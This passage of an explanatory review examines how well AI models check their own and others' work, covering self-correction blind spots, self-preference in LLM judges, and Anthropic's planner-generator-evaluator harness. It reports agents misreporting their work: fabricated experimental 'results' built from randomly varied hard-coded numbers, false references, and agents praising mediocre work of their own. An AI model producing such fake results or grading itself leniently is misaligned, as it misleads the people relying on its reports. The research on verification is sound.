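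Tsui traces the effect to training data. At least half of the examples in the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined contain no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. The median example contains 30 such words in one dataset generated by reasoning models and 170 in another. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent without any training.

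The errors in these tests were planted, and most were mistakes the model would not have made, so the tests are limited evidence for giving the evaluator a fresh context, which moves the draft from the model's own turn into its input. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved those into the user's message. The models then caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them. An evaluator told to look for errors might do better, because Tsui's prompts did not ask for a check. Even so, the low rates suggest that moving a model's own mistakes into its input rarely helps it find them.

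The blind spot isn't universal either. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, altered steps in the written reasoning of several open models and let them continue. The models often recovered within the same output, sometimes by pointing out the error and sometimes by working around it without mentioning it. Models without special training in long reasoning did this too. The position of the error may partly explain the difference from Tsui's result, because a model that is still working can run into a contradiction, while one that has just stated a final answer has little left to write.

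### Checking by the same model, a relative or a stranger

If a model is less likely to detect its own errors than other errors, a different model should be better at evaluating its work. Lu and colleagues ran the largest test of this. They measured verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the drafts that pass a check minus the accuracy of all drafts.

They used 37 open models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A family is a line of models from one developer, such as Qwen3 or Llama 3, and the study counted versions with and without post-training as separate families. (Post-training is the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason at length.) The models worked on nine benchmarks:

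- three synthetic tasks: Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, a type of logic puzzle;
- two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the AIME competition;
- four sets of questions on common sense, graduate-level science, and school and university subjects.

Each evaluator received a problem and a proposed answer, wrote out its reasoning and judged the answer "correct" or "incorrect". Lu and colleagues then sorted the generator-evaluator pairs by whether the evaluator had produced the answer itself, belonged to the same model family as the generator, or came from another family.

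Self-checking brought the smallest gains, and checking by a model from another family brought the largest. Models that were better at solving the problems gave more accurate verdicts overall, but they did not gain more from checking themselves. These stronger models had a higher false acceptance rate on their own answers and on answers from other models in the same family, but a slightly lower one on answers from other families.

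To find out why, Lu and colleagues took the three smallest models from each of four post-trained families and measured how similar the written solutions of any two of these 12 models were. The more a generator's solutions resembled the evaluator's, the more wrong answers the evaluator accepted, even when the two came from different families. The test of whether verifier gain predicts real improvement used the 144 pairs formed from the same 12 models, so it did not include the strongest models in the study.

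Post-training raised the Qwen3 models' problem-solving accuracy by 35.4 points on average and made them much better at checking answers from other model families. But it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced their gain from self-checking.

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check their work while solving the problem. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96 per cent of outputs from Qwen3 and 73 per cent from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1 to 2 per cent from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already fixed the errors it can recognise, the only errors left for a second check are ones it can't recognise. The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence is a count of key phrases, and a model can write "let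 me check" without checking anything.

Some of the gap also arises because an accurate generator makes few errors for any evaluator to remove. When a strong model checks itself, the generator is always accurate, but the same evaluator's cross-family average includes many weaker generators that make more errors.

The gains from using an evaluator also varied by task, and were largest on Sudoku, 3SAT and the two mathematics sets. A finished Sudoku grid takes seconds to check, however long it took to fill in. But checking a fact requires the same knowledge as stating it, and the obvious way to check a matrix product is to multiply the matrices again. On tasks like these last two, an evaluator without tools has no easier job than the generator.

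### Strong models make errors that are harder to catch

Strong self-checkers may also accept more wrong answers because a strong model's errors are more convincing to every evaluator, including itself. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. For each problem, every evaluator judged up to eight answers from each model, half of them right where possible. Evaluators caught far fewer of the errors made by stronger generators, but accepted their right answers only slightly more often.

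Checking helps weak generators most. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the performance gap between Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and the 27-billion-parameter version shrank by 75.7 per cent. With strong generators, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both added little, so a developer could use the cheaper evaluator and lose almost nothing. A better evaluator also made little difference on very easy problems, where there were few errors to catch, and on very hard ones.

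A test of whether models favour their own errors must compare a model's verdicts on its own wrong answers with its verdicts on other models' wrong answers, and adjust for how often other evaluators accept each generator's errors.

### Own errors with the author's name removed

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or which side of the body an abnormality is on. Each of six small open models that accept images and text answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context that contained the image, the question and the answer.

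The models accepted 71.0 per cent of their wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, was about 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. This implies that they accepted about 81 per cent of their right answers, so passing the check multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.14 (81/71).

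To test the effect of authorship, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them without seeing which model had written each one. A statistical model then separated three effects: how lenient each evaluator was, how convincing each generator's errors were, and whether the evaluator had written the answer itself. All six models were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for comparable errors by other models. A model that accepts half of another model's comparable errors would accept 70 per cent of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 90 per cent at 8.53.

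The evaluators saw no names, so hiding authorship evidently doesn't remove the effect. One explanation is that models rate familiar phrasing more highly. Jin and colleagues checked this on a smaller set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and found that the models also favoured their own right answers. On average, the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers, but this difference varied a lot between models. For two of the six, the preference was weaker for wrong answers, and no single model's difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

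Shared blind spots probably explain more. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79.0 per cent of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it, and only about 8 per cent were correct. A model that misreads a scan tends to misread it the same way again, and so to accept its earlier answer even in a fresh context.

The researchers then tried giving the same model a narrower job. In their method, MirageCheck, the model first answers the question again without being shown the accepted answer. A second call, which is not given the image, turns the difference between the two answers into a question about the image, such as which side a shadow is on. A third call answers that question without being given either answer. A final call decides which answer the observation supports, without being told which one was under review.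 This reduced false acceptance from 71.0 to 39.5 per cent. However, the share of right answers it accepted also fell, from about 81 to 62 per cent, and it needed about nine model calls per question.

### Five rounds of feedback from the same model

Jin and colleagues also ran the plain self-check in a loop. In each of five rounds, the model judged its current answer in a fresh context, and the verdict and explanation went into the prompt for its next answer. On two of the datasets, the model had accepted a wrong answer at least once by the fifth round in 75.9 to 98.5 per cent of the cases that started out wrong, depending on the model. Accuracy fell for five of the six models, by as much as 17.2 points.

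The acceptance figures are partly a result of the number of rounds, because an evaluator that passes 71 per cent of wrong answers in one check will pass more of them in five. They are still the relevant figures for a loop that stops the first time the evaluator passes an answer, as most generator-evaluator loops do. In nearly all of those cases, such a loop would have returned a wrong answer that the evaluator had approved. The fall in accuracy is harder to generalize to other systems, because the prompt for the next answer included the verdict and a request for "a corrected answer", which may have led the models to change answers that were right.

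A larger run covered all five datasets, with 6,000 cases for each kind of evaluator. Average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 per cent with the plain self-check and was almost unchanged at 41.3 per cent with MirageCheck. MirageCheck accepted 42.7 per cent of the initially wrong cases at some point, compared with 87.7 per cent for the plain self-check. In the revision formula, the catch rate rose but the fix rate stayed low, because the models could not produce the right answer even after a rejection.

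Medical images seem to be an especially hard case. In a sample comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on them than on ordinary images. Jin and colleagues warn against concluding that every feedback loop degrades, and the models tested were also far smaller than the strongest ones of 2026.

### Self-preference when the criteria are exact

People commonly give an evaluator precise criteria to make it less lenient. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether such criteria also remove self-preference bias, a model's tendency to judge its own outputs more favourably than they deserve. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged their own and one another's outputs, one criterion at a time.

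Two of the three test sets had criteria that a program can check, so the right verdict was known. In IFEval, a typical criterion is that a text contains no commas. In LiveCodeBench, the criterion is that a program passes a particular test, and the judge had to predict the result by reading the code. For each judge, Pombal and colleagues divided the false acceptance rate on its own outputs by the rate on outputs from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

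| Judge | Ratio on LiveCodeBench | Share of verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 77% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 65% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97 per cent of its verdicts right, but it also had by far the highest ratio. It probably made few false acceptances, and a large share of them were on its own programs. This is a problem for self-checking, because a developer who tested GPT-5 as a judge of other models' code would get an excellent result that did not apply to GPT-5's own code.

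As with the medical images, GPT-5's errors might be harder for any judge to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how often all 12 judges got them right and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and the easiest group had no cases to compare. Claude Sonnet's ratio stayed above 1 in all four. So difficulty explains part of the effect for GPT-5, but not all of it.

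The effect was much weaker on IFEval. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Judges can check for commas by looking at the text, whereas predicting whether a program passes a test means working through the same logic that the generator got wrong. This fits the explanation based on shared blind spots, although Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was associated with a model's ability to recognise its own outputs.

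The third test set, HealthBench, contains medical conversations and human-written criteria, many of which are matters of judgment. No program could determine the right verdict, so the researchers used the majority vote of five large judges. GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 points more on a 100-point scale than its general leniency would predict, enough to change the order of closely matched models. The smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 extra points. Both Llama models were stricter with their own outputs than with those of other models. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy.

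Self-preference was considerably weaker with precise criteria than when judges had to choose between two complete outputs. A majority vote of five judges from different families also reduced it but did not eliminate it. In a harness such as Anthropic's grading service, where the same model writes and grades, at least some models are still more likely to miss their own errors than a judge from another family would be, even with a carefully written rubric.

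### Strict reviewers and partial ones

Studies of self-preference can mistake general leniency for a model's bias toward its own replies. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), Keeman and Keeman, whose company makes a tool for assessing the psychological safety of chatbots, had three commercial models score replies to users in distress on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored its own replies 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, which the paper presents as self-preference. But Gemini scored the whole set about 0.7 points higher than the average of the other two, so leniency accounts for most of the difference. Claude scored its own replies 0.12 points lower than the other judges did, and the paper describes it as mildly self-critical. Since Claude was about 0.6 points stricter in general, the same adjustment makes it appear to favor its own replies.

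*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) found that strictness mattered more than partiality in a much longer task. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code) each produced 39 computer science papers, including the ideas and experiments. Each agent then reviewed all 117 papers, with access to the code and logs, and scored them from 0 to 10.

| Reviewer | Papers by Claude Code | Papers by Codex | Papers by Kimi Code |
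|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Kimi Code gave scores averaging 2.8 points higher than Codex's, and it scored its own papers lowest of the three sets of papers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that differences between reviewers outweigh self-favouring. The table supports this, but it also shows some self-favouring. After adjusting for each reviewer's strictness and each author's average score, agents scored their own papers about half a point higher than other papers. Codex also scored its own papers a full point higher than Claude Code's, while the other two reviewers scored Claude Code's higher.

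Codex may have had good reason to rank its own papers first. The researchers inspected the papers by hand and found that the text did not match the code or results in 5 per cent of Codex's papers, compared with 31 per cent of Claude Code's. A reviewer that gives weight to such mismatches would rank Codex's papers first, whoever had written them.

Because reviewers differ in strictness, a harness that stops when a score reaches a fixed threshold will let through more or less work depending on the reviewer. At a threshold of 5, the average paper from every agent would pass with Kimi Code as the reviewer, while none of these average papers would pass with Codex.

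### Whether self-revision improved the papers

The same study is the best evidence here for self-checking. Each agent scored its own work after the idea, the experiments and the written paper, and revised it if the score was below a threshold, for up to three rounds. The average change in score per revision was as follows.

| Agent | Idea | Experiments | Written paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +2.1 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
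| Codex | +0.4 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Kimi Code | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.6 |

Revising the experiments raised the score at least 78 per cent of the time for every agent. Unlike GPT-3.5 rereading its own arithmetic in Huang's study, an agent that reviews its experiments can get new information by reading logs, running missing comparisons and fixing code that crashed.

But the agents gave themselves these scores, and the procedure tends to raise scores even if the work doesn't improve. Only work with a low score was revised. If scores vary from one reading to the next, some of that work scored low by chance and would tend to score higher on a second reading. An agent may also raise the score because it can see that it made the changes it requested in its own review. Independent reviewers would have to score the versions from before and after each revision, without knowing which was which, to separate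 these effects from real improvement.

The finished papers give some reason for doubt. Kimi Code's reported gains were the largest for ideas and written papers, and tied for the largest for experiments. But the researchers found results or methods that did not match the files in 77 per cent of its papers, and false references in 72 per cent. In one paper, the "results" came from a program that added random variation to numbers the agent had written into it.

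Reviews by an outside system could also be too generous. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, about the same as the 5.42 it gave to human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. But it barely distinguished accepted human papers from rejected ones, scoring them 0.25 points apart, while the conference's own reviewers had scored them 1.52 points apart. When the three agents reviewed the same papers with access to the code and logs, each author's average score was 0.42 to 0.86 points lower. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

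## Building applications with a planner, a generator and an evaluator: Anthropic's 2026 experiment

An evaluator can test software by using it as a customer would, as well as by reading code and logs. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes such an evaluator, which works with a planner and a generator. Rajasekaran is on Anthropic's Labs team, and Anthropic published the article in March 2026.

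The project aimed to get Claude to design web pages that didn't look generic, and to build complete applications from a request of one to four sentences without human help. Earlier harnesses had greatly improved Claude's performance at both, but progress had stalled.

### Long tasks and lenient self-assessment

The first obstacle was that on long jobs, the agent lost track of what it was doing as its context window filled up. Some models also began to wrap up early as they neared their apparent context limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't stop this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic's earlier harness used context resets, which ended the session and started a new agent with an empty context and a written handoff.

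In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Rajasekaran's colleagues Prabaker and Wilson (2026) explain how that harness worked. A first agent turned the request into a list of features, each marked as passing or not passing its tests. In every later session, an agent read the list and a progress file, checked that the application still started, built one feature, tested it in a browser and recorded the result. Resets used extra tokens and time, and each new agent had only the information that the previous one had written down.

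The second obstacle was self-assessment. Agents confidently praised their own work even when a person would have found it mediocre, especially in design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. Rajasekaran had a separate agent judge the work instead. That agent was still lenient, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make a generator critical of its own work. This is an engineer's experience rather than a measurement, but it is plausible for software, because anyone can tell that a button doesn't work by clicking it, even if the button is hard to fix.

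Rajasekaran took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and both learn from the results. In this experiment neither model learned, and only the work and the text in each agent's context changed from round to round.

### The web-design loop

For web pages, Rajasekaran wrote four criteria and put them in the prompts of both agents:

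- Design quality: the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a mood of its own.
- Originality: the page shows deliberate choices, and avoids templates and typical AI patterns such as purple gradients over white cards.
- Craft: spacing, contrast, colour harmony and the hierarchy of type are technically sound.
- Functionality: a user can understand the page and complete tasks without guessing.

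The first two criteria counted for more because Claude already did well on the others. To calibrate the evaluator, Rajasekaran gave it example designs with detailed breakdowns of their scores. These examples brought the evaluator's scores closer to Rajasekaran's taste and reduced how much they drifted from one round to the next.

In each round, the generator wrote a page and the evaluator opened it in a browser through Playwright, a tool that lets a program click, scroll and take screenshots. After exploring the page, the evaluator scored it on each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the design or, if the scores were not improving, started again in a different style. A run took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours.

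The best-known result is a site for a fictional Dutch art museum. After nine rounds it was a polished dark landing page, much as Rajasekaran had expected. In the tenth, the generator discarded it and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor and pictures on the walls, where visitors walk through doorways to reach other galleries. Prabaker and Wilson credit the separation of roles, since an evaluator can reject a direction even after the generator has put a lot of work into it. But the generator also had an explicit instruction to change direction when scores stalled, and a single agent could receive the same instruction.

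Scores generally rose and then levelled off, while the designs grew more complicated as the generator responded to criticism. Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, so the scores still differed from the taste they were calibrated to match. This is a reason to save every version, since a harness that returns only the final draft would lose the better one.

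The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the criteria made different pages look more alike. Even the first draft, before any feedback, was noticeably better than a page made without the criteria, so part of the improvement came from better instructions, as in Self-Refine. Rajasekaran doesn't report a blind comparison between final pages and first drafts that used the same criteria, which would be needed to isolate the evaluator's effect.

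### Agreeing on "done" before writing code

For whole applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, which expanded the short request into a product specification. The planner was told to be ambitious about scope but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in those would spread through everything built on them. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the earlier harness had this problem because its first agent could list hundreds of features and commit later sessions to bad design decisions.

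The generator built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and checked its own work before handing it over. The evaluator then clicked through the running application and tested the interface, the server and the contents of the database. It graded the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion had a minimum score, and missing any one of them failed the sprint, so an attractive interface couldn't make up for a function that didn't work.

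Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator negotiated a "sprint contract" that defined what a finished feature had to do. The generator proposed what to build and how to test it. The evaluator objected to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases, and they exchanged files until they agreed. The contract for the level editor of a game-making program had 27 criteria. One was that a user could drag the mouse to fill a rectangle with a chosen tile, which is far easier to judge than a general requirement that the editor work.

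A contract also sets the standard before a draft exists, so the standard can't be adjusted to excuse the draft. Its weakness is that the generator helps write the criteria it will be judged by, and a behaviour that both agents leave out may go untested. The harness limits this risk by regularly putting the planner's specification back into both agents' contexts. In Anthropic's grading service, by contrast, the generator does not help write the rubric.

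The agents communicated only through files. Prabaker and Wilson report that Anthropic tried showing the evaluator the generator's full working record but preferred a short, structured handoff, because reading the generator's reasoning can give the evaluator the same mistaken confidence.

*EdgeBench* (2026) provides some outside evidence for explicit completion criteria. It tested a mode in which an agent sets a goal at the start and marks it complete only after validating the work. Over the same 12 hours, this mode often did better than the plain harness, though not for every task and model. The same agent set the goal and marked it complete, so the result supports stating a goal but doesn't show whether adding a second agent helps.

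### One request, two game makers

Rajasekaran compared the full harness with a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, by giving them the same one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. The program had to include editors for levels and for sprites (the small pictures that represent characters and objects), and a mode for playing the resulting game.

| | Single agent | Planner, generator and evaluator |
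|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Play mode | Characters appear but don't respond to the keys | The player can move a character through a level |
| Other faults | Cramped panels, wasted space, no guidance on the order of steps | Character overlaps a platform, one wall is too high to jump, still no guidance on the order of steps |

The single agent's program looked plausible at first. It had a drawing canvas, a palette and a preview of the animation. But the code that should have connected the characters to the game engine was broken, and nothing on the screen showed this.

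The harness produced a program that worked and was also larger. The planner had turned the sentence into 16 features over ten sprints, including sound, animation, shareable games and an AI assistant for designing levels.

Rajasekaran lists three of the bugs the evaluator found. The rectangle tool placed tiles only where the drag began and ended. The Delete key did nothing to a selected object, because the code required two values to be set and a click set only one. A request to reorder the frames of an animation failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. Prabaker and Wilson add that the code with this last bug had passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately.

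The evaluator's reports were specific enough to act on at once. The one about the Delete key, for example, gave the line of code and the condition that should replace it. Prabaker and Wilson recommend that the evaluator do less than this, reporting the fault and leaving the generator to work out the cause.

### Correcting the evaluator from its logs

The first evaluators were poor testers. They found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. They also tested only the obvious uses of a feature, so they missed subtler bugs.

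Rajasekaran corrected this by reading the evaluator's logs for verdicts that a person would have disputed and rewriting its prompt to address them. The grading seemed reasonable after several rounds. Prabaker and Wilson advise reading the complete log instead of a summary, because a summary may report the wrong action but omit the observation that led to it. They sometimes have another agent search the logs first for the point where a run went wrong.

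This procedure reduces false acceptances, at least of the kinds that appear in the logs. It could also increase false rejections, since every correction pushes the evaluator to be stricter. Rajasekaran measured neither rate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, recommends comparing a model's grades with those of human experts, including test cases where the right behaviour is to do nothing, and starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Applying these safeguards here would mean testing the evaluator on a set of features known to work and another known to be broken, none of them used to write its prompt.

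Even the corrected evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tested thoroughly.

### Removing parts for a stronger model

The harness was slow and expensive, so Rajasekaran tried to simplify it. Rajasekaran reasoned that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that a better model may make that assumption false. At first Rajasekaran removed a lot at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time.

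Rajasekaran had already removed context resets because Opus 4.5 showed little context anxiety. (Prabaker and Wilson date this change to Opus 4.6.) With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also dropped the sprints, so the generator built the whole application in one session and the evaluator judged it at the end. The planner stayed because without it the generator started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

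Rajasekaran tested the simpler harness with a request for a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hr 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hr 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
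| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |

The three evaluations together cost $10.39, only 8 per cent of the total. Most of the added cost came from the second and third builds, which acted on the evaluations and cost another $42.77. The loop therefore raised the cost of the planned application by about three quarters, from $71.54 to $124.70.

In the first evaluation, the evaluator praised the design but listed basic functions that appeared on screen but didn't work. Users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline, the instruments had no controls, and the effects had no graphical editors. The generator then spent an hour on repairs. In the second evaluation, the evaluator found that the record button changed state without recording anything and that users still couldn't split clips or resize them by dragging an edge. The generator had only partly fixed the effects, which now had sliders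 but still no graphs. Rajasekaran quotes nothing from the third evaluation.

The finished program had a working timeline, mixer and playback controls, and its built-in agent could assemble a short song from written instructions. Prabaker and Wilson say the program was well developed but the music was poor. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could confirm that a control worked but couldn't judge the sound.

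### How much the evaluator contributed

The bug reports are the best evidence that the evaluator helped, because they describe faults in running software that the generator had handed over as finished. The game-maker comparison is much weaker evidence. The single agent had no plan and no evaluator, and the planner also had access to Anthropic's design guidelines, so some of the improvement may have come from the plan, the guidelines or the extra hours of work.

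The experiment also lacked a baseline at equal cost. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times. If only one run in ten produced a playable game, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that at least one of the 22 worked, and pressing an arrow key in each game would be enough to identify it. That game maker would still lack the features the planner had added. A closer comparison would give a single agent the same plan, browser and $200 budget, with instructions to test every feature.

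Rajasekaran reports one run of each system, although Anthropic's guide recommends several trials because agents' results vary between runs. Rajasekaran also wrote the criteria, adjusted the evaluator to fit them and judged the results, knowing which system had produced each. The music program was a different task, built with a different model and without a comparison run, so its lower cost doesn't show how much the simplification saved. Prabaker and Wilson present the game maker as an expensive experiment and think scores can hardly be compared between products or runs. They add that the full pattern mainly suits new projects, and they could not name an internal production tool built with it from start to finish.

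Other researchers have separated planning from checking. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness with and without each of its parts on 104 everyday tasks, such as editing a slide deck.

| Configuration | Average score (0 to 1) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 min |
| Splitting the task into parts | 0.804 | 38.1 min |
| Final check and repair | 0.804 | 29.7 min |
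| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 min |

Checking alone did as well as planning alone and took much less time. But in that setup the harness sent only about four of the 104 tasks for repair. Those repairs could explain the whole gain only if each task went from almost no marks to almost full marks, so some of the gain is probably variation between runs.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) found that a written plan and a final check had different effects on agents handling requests in a simulated shop, such as returns and changes to orders. The plan raised the success rate by 7.2 points compared with shuffled words of the same length. The final check refused 61 per cent of wrong outcomes and 17 per cent of correct ones, for less than a cent per request. It cut the share of runs in which the harness accepted a wrong outcome from 57 to 21 per cent, but could not raise the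 success rate, because nothing happened after a refusal. A separate configuration that evaluated and repaired the work succeeded 36 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for the plain agent, and cost twice as much. The final check had access to only the last few messages and not to the shop's database, so Anthropic's evaluator, which could use a browser, had far better evidence.

An elaborate harness can lose its entire advantage when simpler systems get the same budget. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave different systems the same model, hardware and time to solve machine-learning problems. With every strong model they tried, one long session of a coding agent with a few simple tools matched or beat four specialised harnesses. These tasks suit a lone agent better than building a game maker does, because the agent can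 measure its progress at any time by scoring its predictions on held-out data.

### Whether an evaluator pays only near the generator's limit

Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the generator cannot do the task reliably alone. The applications were at the limit of what Opus 4.5 could do reliably alone, and the evaluator caught important faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more tasks reliably alone. The evaluator became unnecessary overhead for those tasks, though it still helped with the hardest parts of a build.

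The revision formula is stricter, because an evaluator that is no longer needed can lower accuracy as well as waste money. Even the more lenient evaluator in the earlier example would reduce a generator's accuracy from 95 per cent to about 92 per cent. An evaluator also doesn't help when the task is far too hard, because the generator can't make the repairs.

In tests of Anthropic's grading service, the gains were largest on the hardest problems, which is consistent with Rajasekaran's claim. However, Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, an earlier announcement, reports the same gain of up to 10 points for the service as a whole, in tests of structured file generation. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the grader.

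A reviewer can also be useless on some tasks even when the average score rises. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (Joshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared a harness made up of a planner, workers and a reviewer with a direct answer from the model on 53 health tasks. The overall score rose by 19.9 points, but the median change per task was a loss of 1.5 points. This suggests that the harness greatly improved a minority of answers and did not help the typical one. The average cost rose from $0.29 to $2.13, so a developer who could identify the difficult tasks beforehand would use the full harness only on those.

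Whether stronger models need less of a harness depends on the task. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Model* that stronger models needed less when repairing bugs in existing software. One elaborate harness beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The pattern reversed when models had to write a whole program that reproduced the behaviour of an existing one, and only the strongest models consistently benefited from the more complex harness. The most useful single addition was a set of specialised subagents that studied the original program, compared the new one with it and reviewed the submission. They raised one model's score by 5.9 points and another's by 4.5, whereas general-purpose subagents lowered both scores.

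Hu and colleagues also found that compressing the context lowered the two models' scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, apparently because it dropped requirements and details of earlier debugging. Rajasekaran had replaced resets with compaction after seeing that Opus 4.5 stayed on task, but the same change could worsen results with another model or on a job with more details to remember.

A stronger model also makes a better evaluator, which complicates the idea of a single moving limit. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a model reviewed each step proposed by another copy of itself and could replace the step before the harness carried it out. Compared with a harness written in ordinary code, this raised the success rate by 1 and 4 points for the two strongest of four models and lowered it by 1 and 12 points for the two weakest. The weakest model replaced 66 per cent of the steps it reviewed, doing more harm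 than good. When Rajasekaran moved from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the generator and the evaluator both improved, so the experience doesn't show how much a stronger generator would gain from the old evaluator.

As models improve, the usefulness of planning may change differently from that of checking. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a task list to keep up to date. The list helped weaker models solve more problems, but with stronger ones it mainly saved money by reducing repeated checks after an edit. Rajasekaran's planner instead decides how much to build, which may be why it remained useful with Opus 4.6.

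Part of the disagreement is about measurement. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a study of very small models, notes that published predictions disagree on whether stronger models gain more or less from a harness, and gets either result depending on how it calculates the gain. For example, if a harness raises a weak model's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent and a strong model's from 90 to 95, the strong model gains half as many percentage points, but the harness removes half of its failures, compared with a fifth of the weak model's.

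Liu predicts that parts that make up for a model's weakness, such as detailed instructions, will tend to become unnecessary as models improve. Liu expects separate roles and a limited context for each agent to last, because they don't obviously depend on how strong the model is. Rajasekaran removed the resets and sprints but kept the planner, generator and evaluator as separate agents, which mostly fits this prediction. But Rajasekaran kept the evaluator because it was still finding faults, and would drop it for any task that the generator could already do reliably.

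## Programs as evaluators: spreadsheets, proof checkers and tests written by agents

Rajasekaran's evaluator could click a button and observe that nothing happened, but a language model still decided what to click and whether the result was a fault. A program can make some or all of these judgments instead, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics, which confirms that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. These are external checks, because they base the judgment on something outside any language model.

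An external check avoids the blind spots that a generator and a language-model evaluator often share. A spreadsheet engine, for example, calculates a formula whether or not either agent understands it, and a confident explanation from the generator doesn't affect the result.

A program checks only the condition that someone wrote down. Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the test requires each number in the output to be at least as large as the one before. A function that always returns an empty list passes. The test ran correctly, but it didn't fully describe what the user wanted. Similarly, a proof checker can establish that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

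### Recalculating a spreadsheet

In July 2026 Dastidar published a study of Leni, an AI business analyst that edits spreadsheets and answers research questions. Dastidar founded and runs the company that sells Leni, and the team that built the system also tested it. Nobody outside the company has replicated the results.

The spreadsheet test used the 400 tasks in SpreadsheetBench Verified, a public benchmark in which a task fails if any cell in the answer area is wrong. Leni handles each task in five steps.

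1. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook and saves it.
2. LibreOffice, a free office suite, recalculates every formula.
3. A separate piece of code reads the recalculated values back from the file.
4. A small model, which Leni trained for this job, compares the values with the task and either confirms the workbook or flags a discrepancy.
5. If the small model flags something, Opus makes a targeted correction and the check runs again, for at most two rounds.

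The recalculation is needed because Opus edits the file through a Python library that stores formulas without computing them, so Opus can save a formula without seeing its value.

| Configuration | Tasks right | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 with a three-line prompt | 321 | 80.25% |
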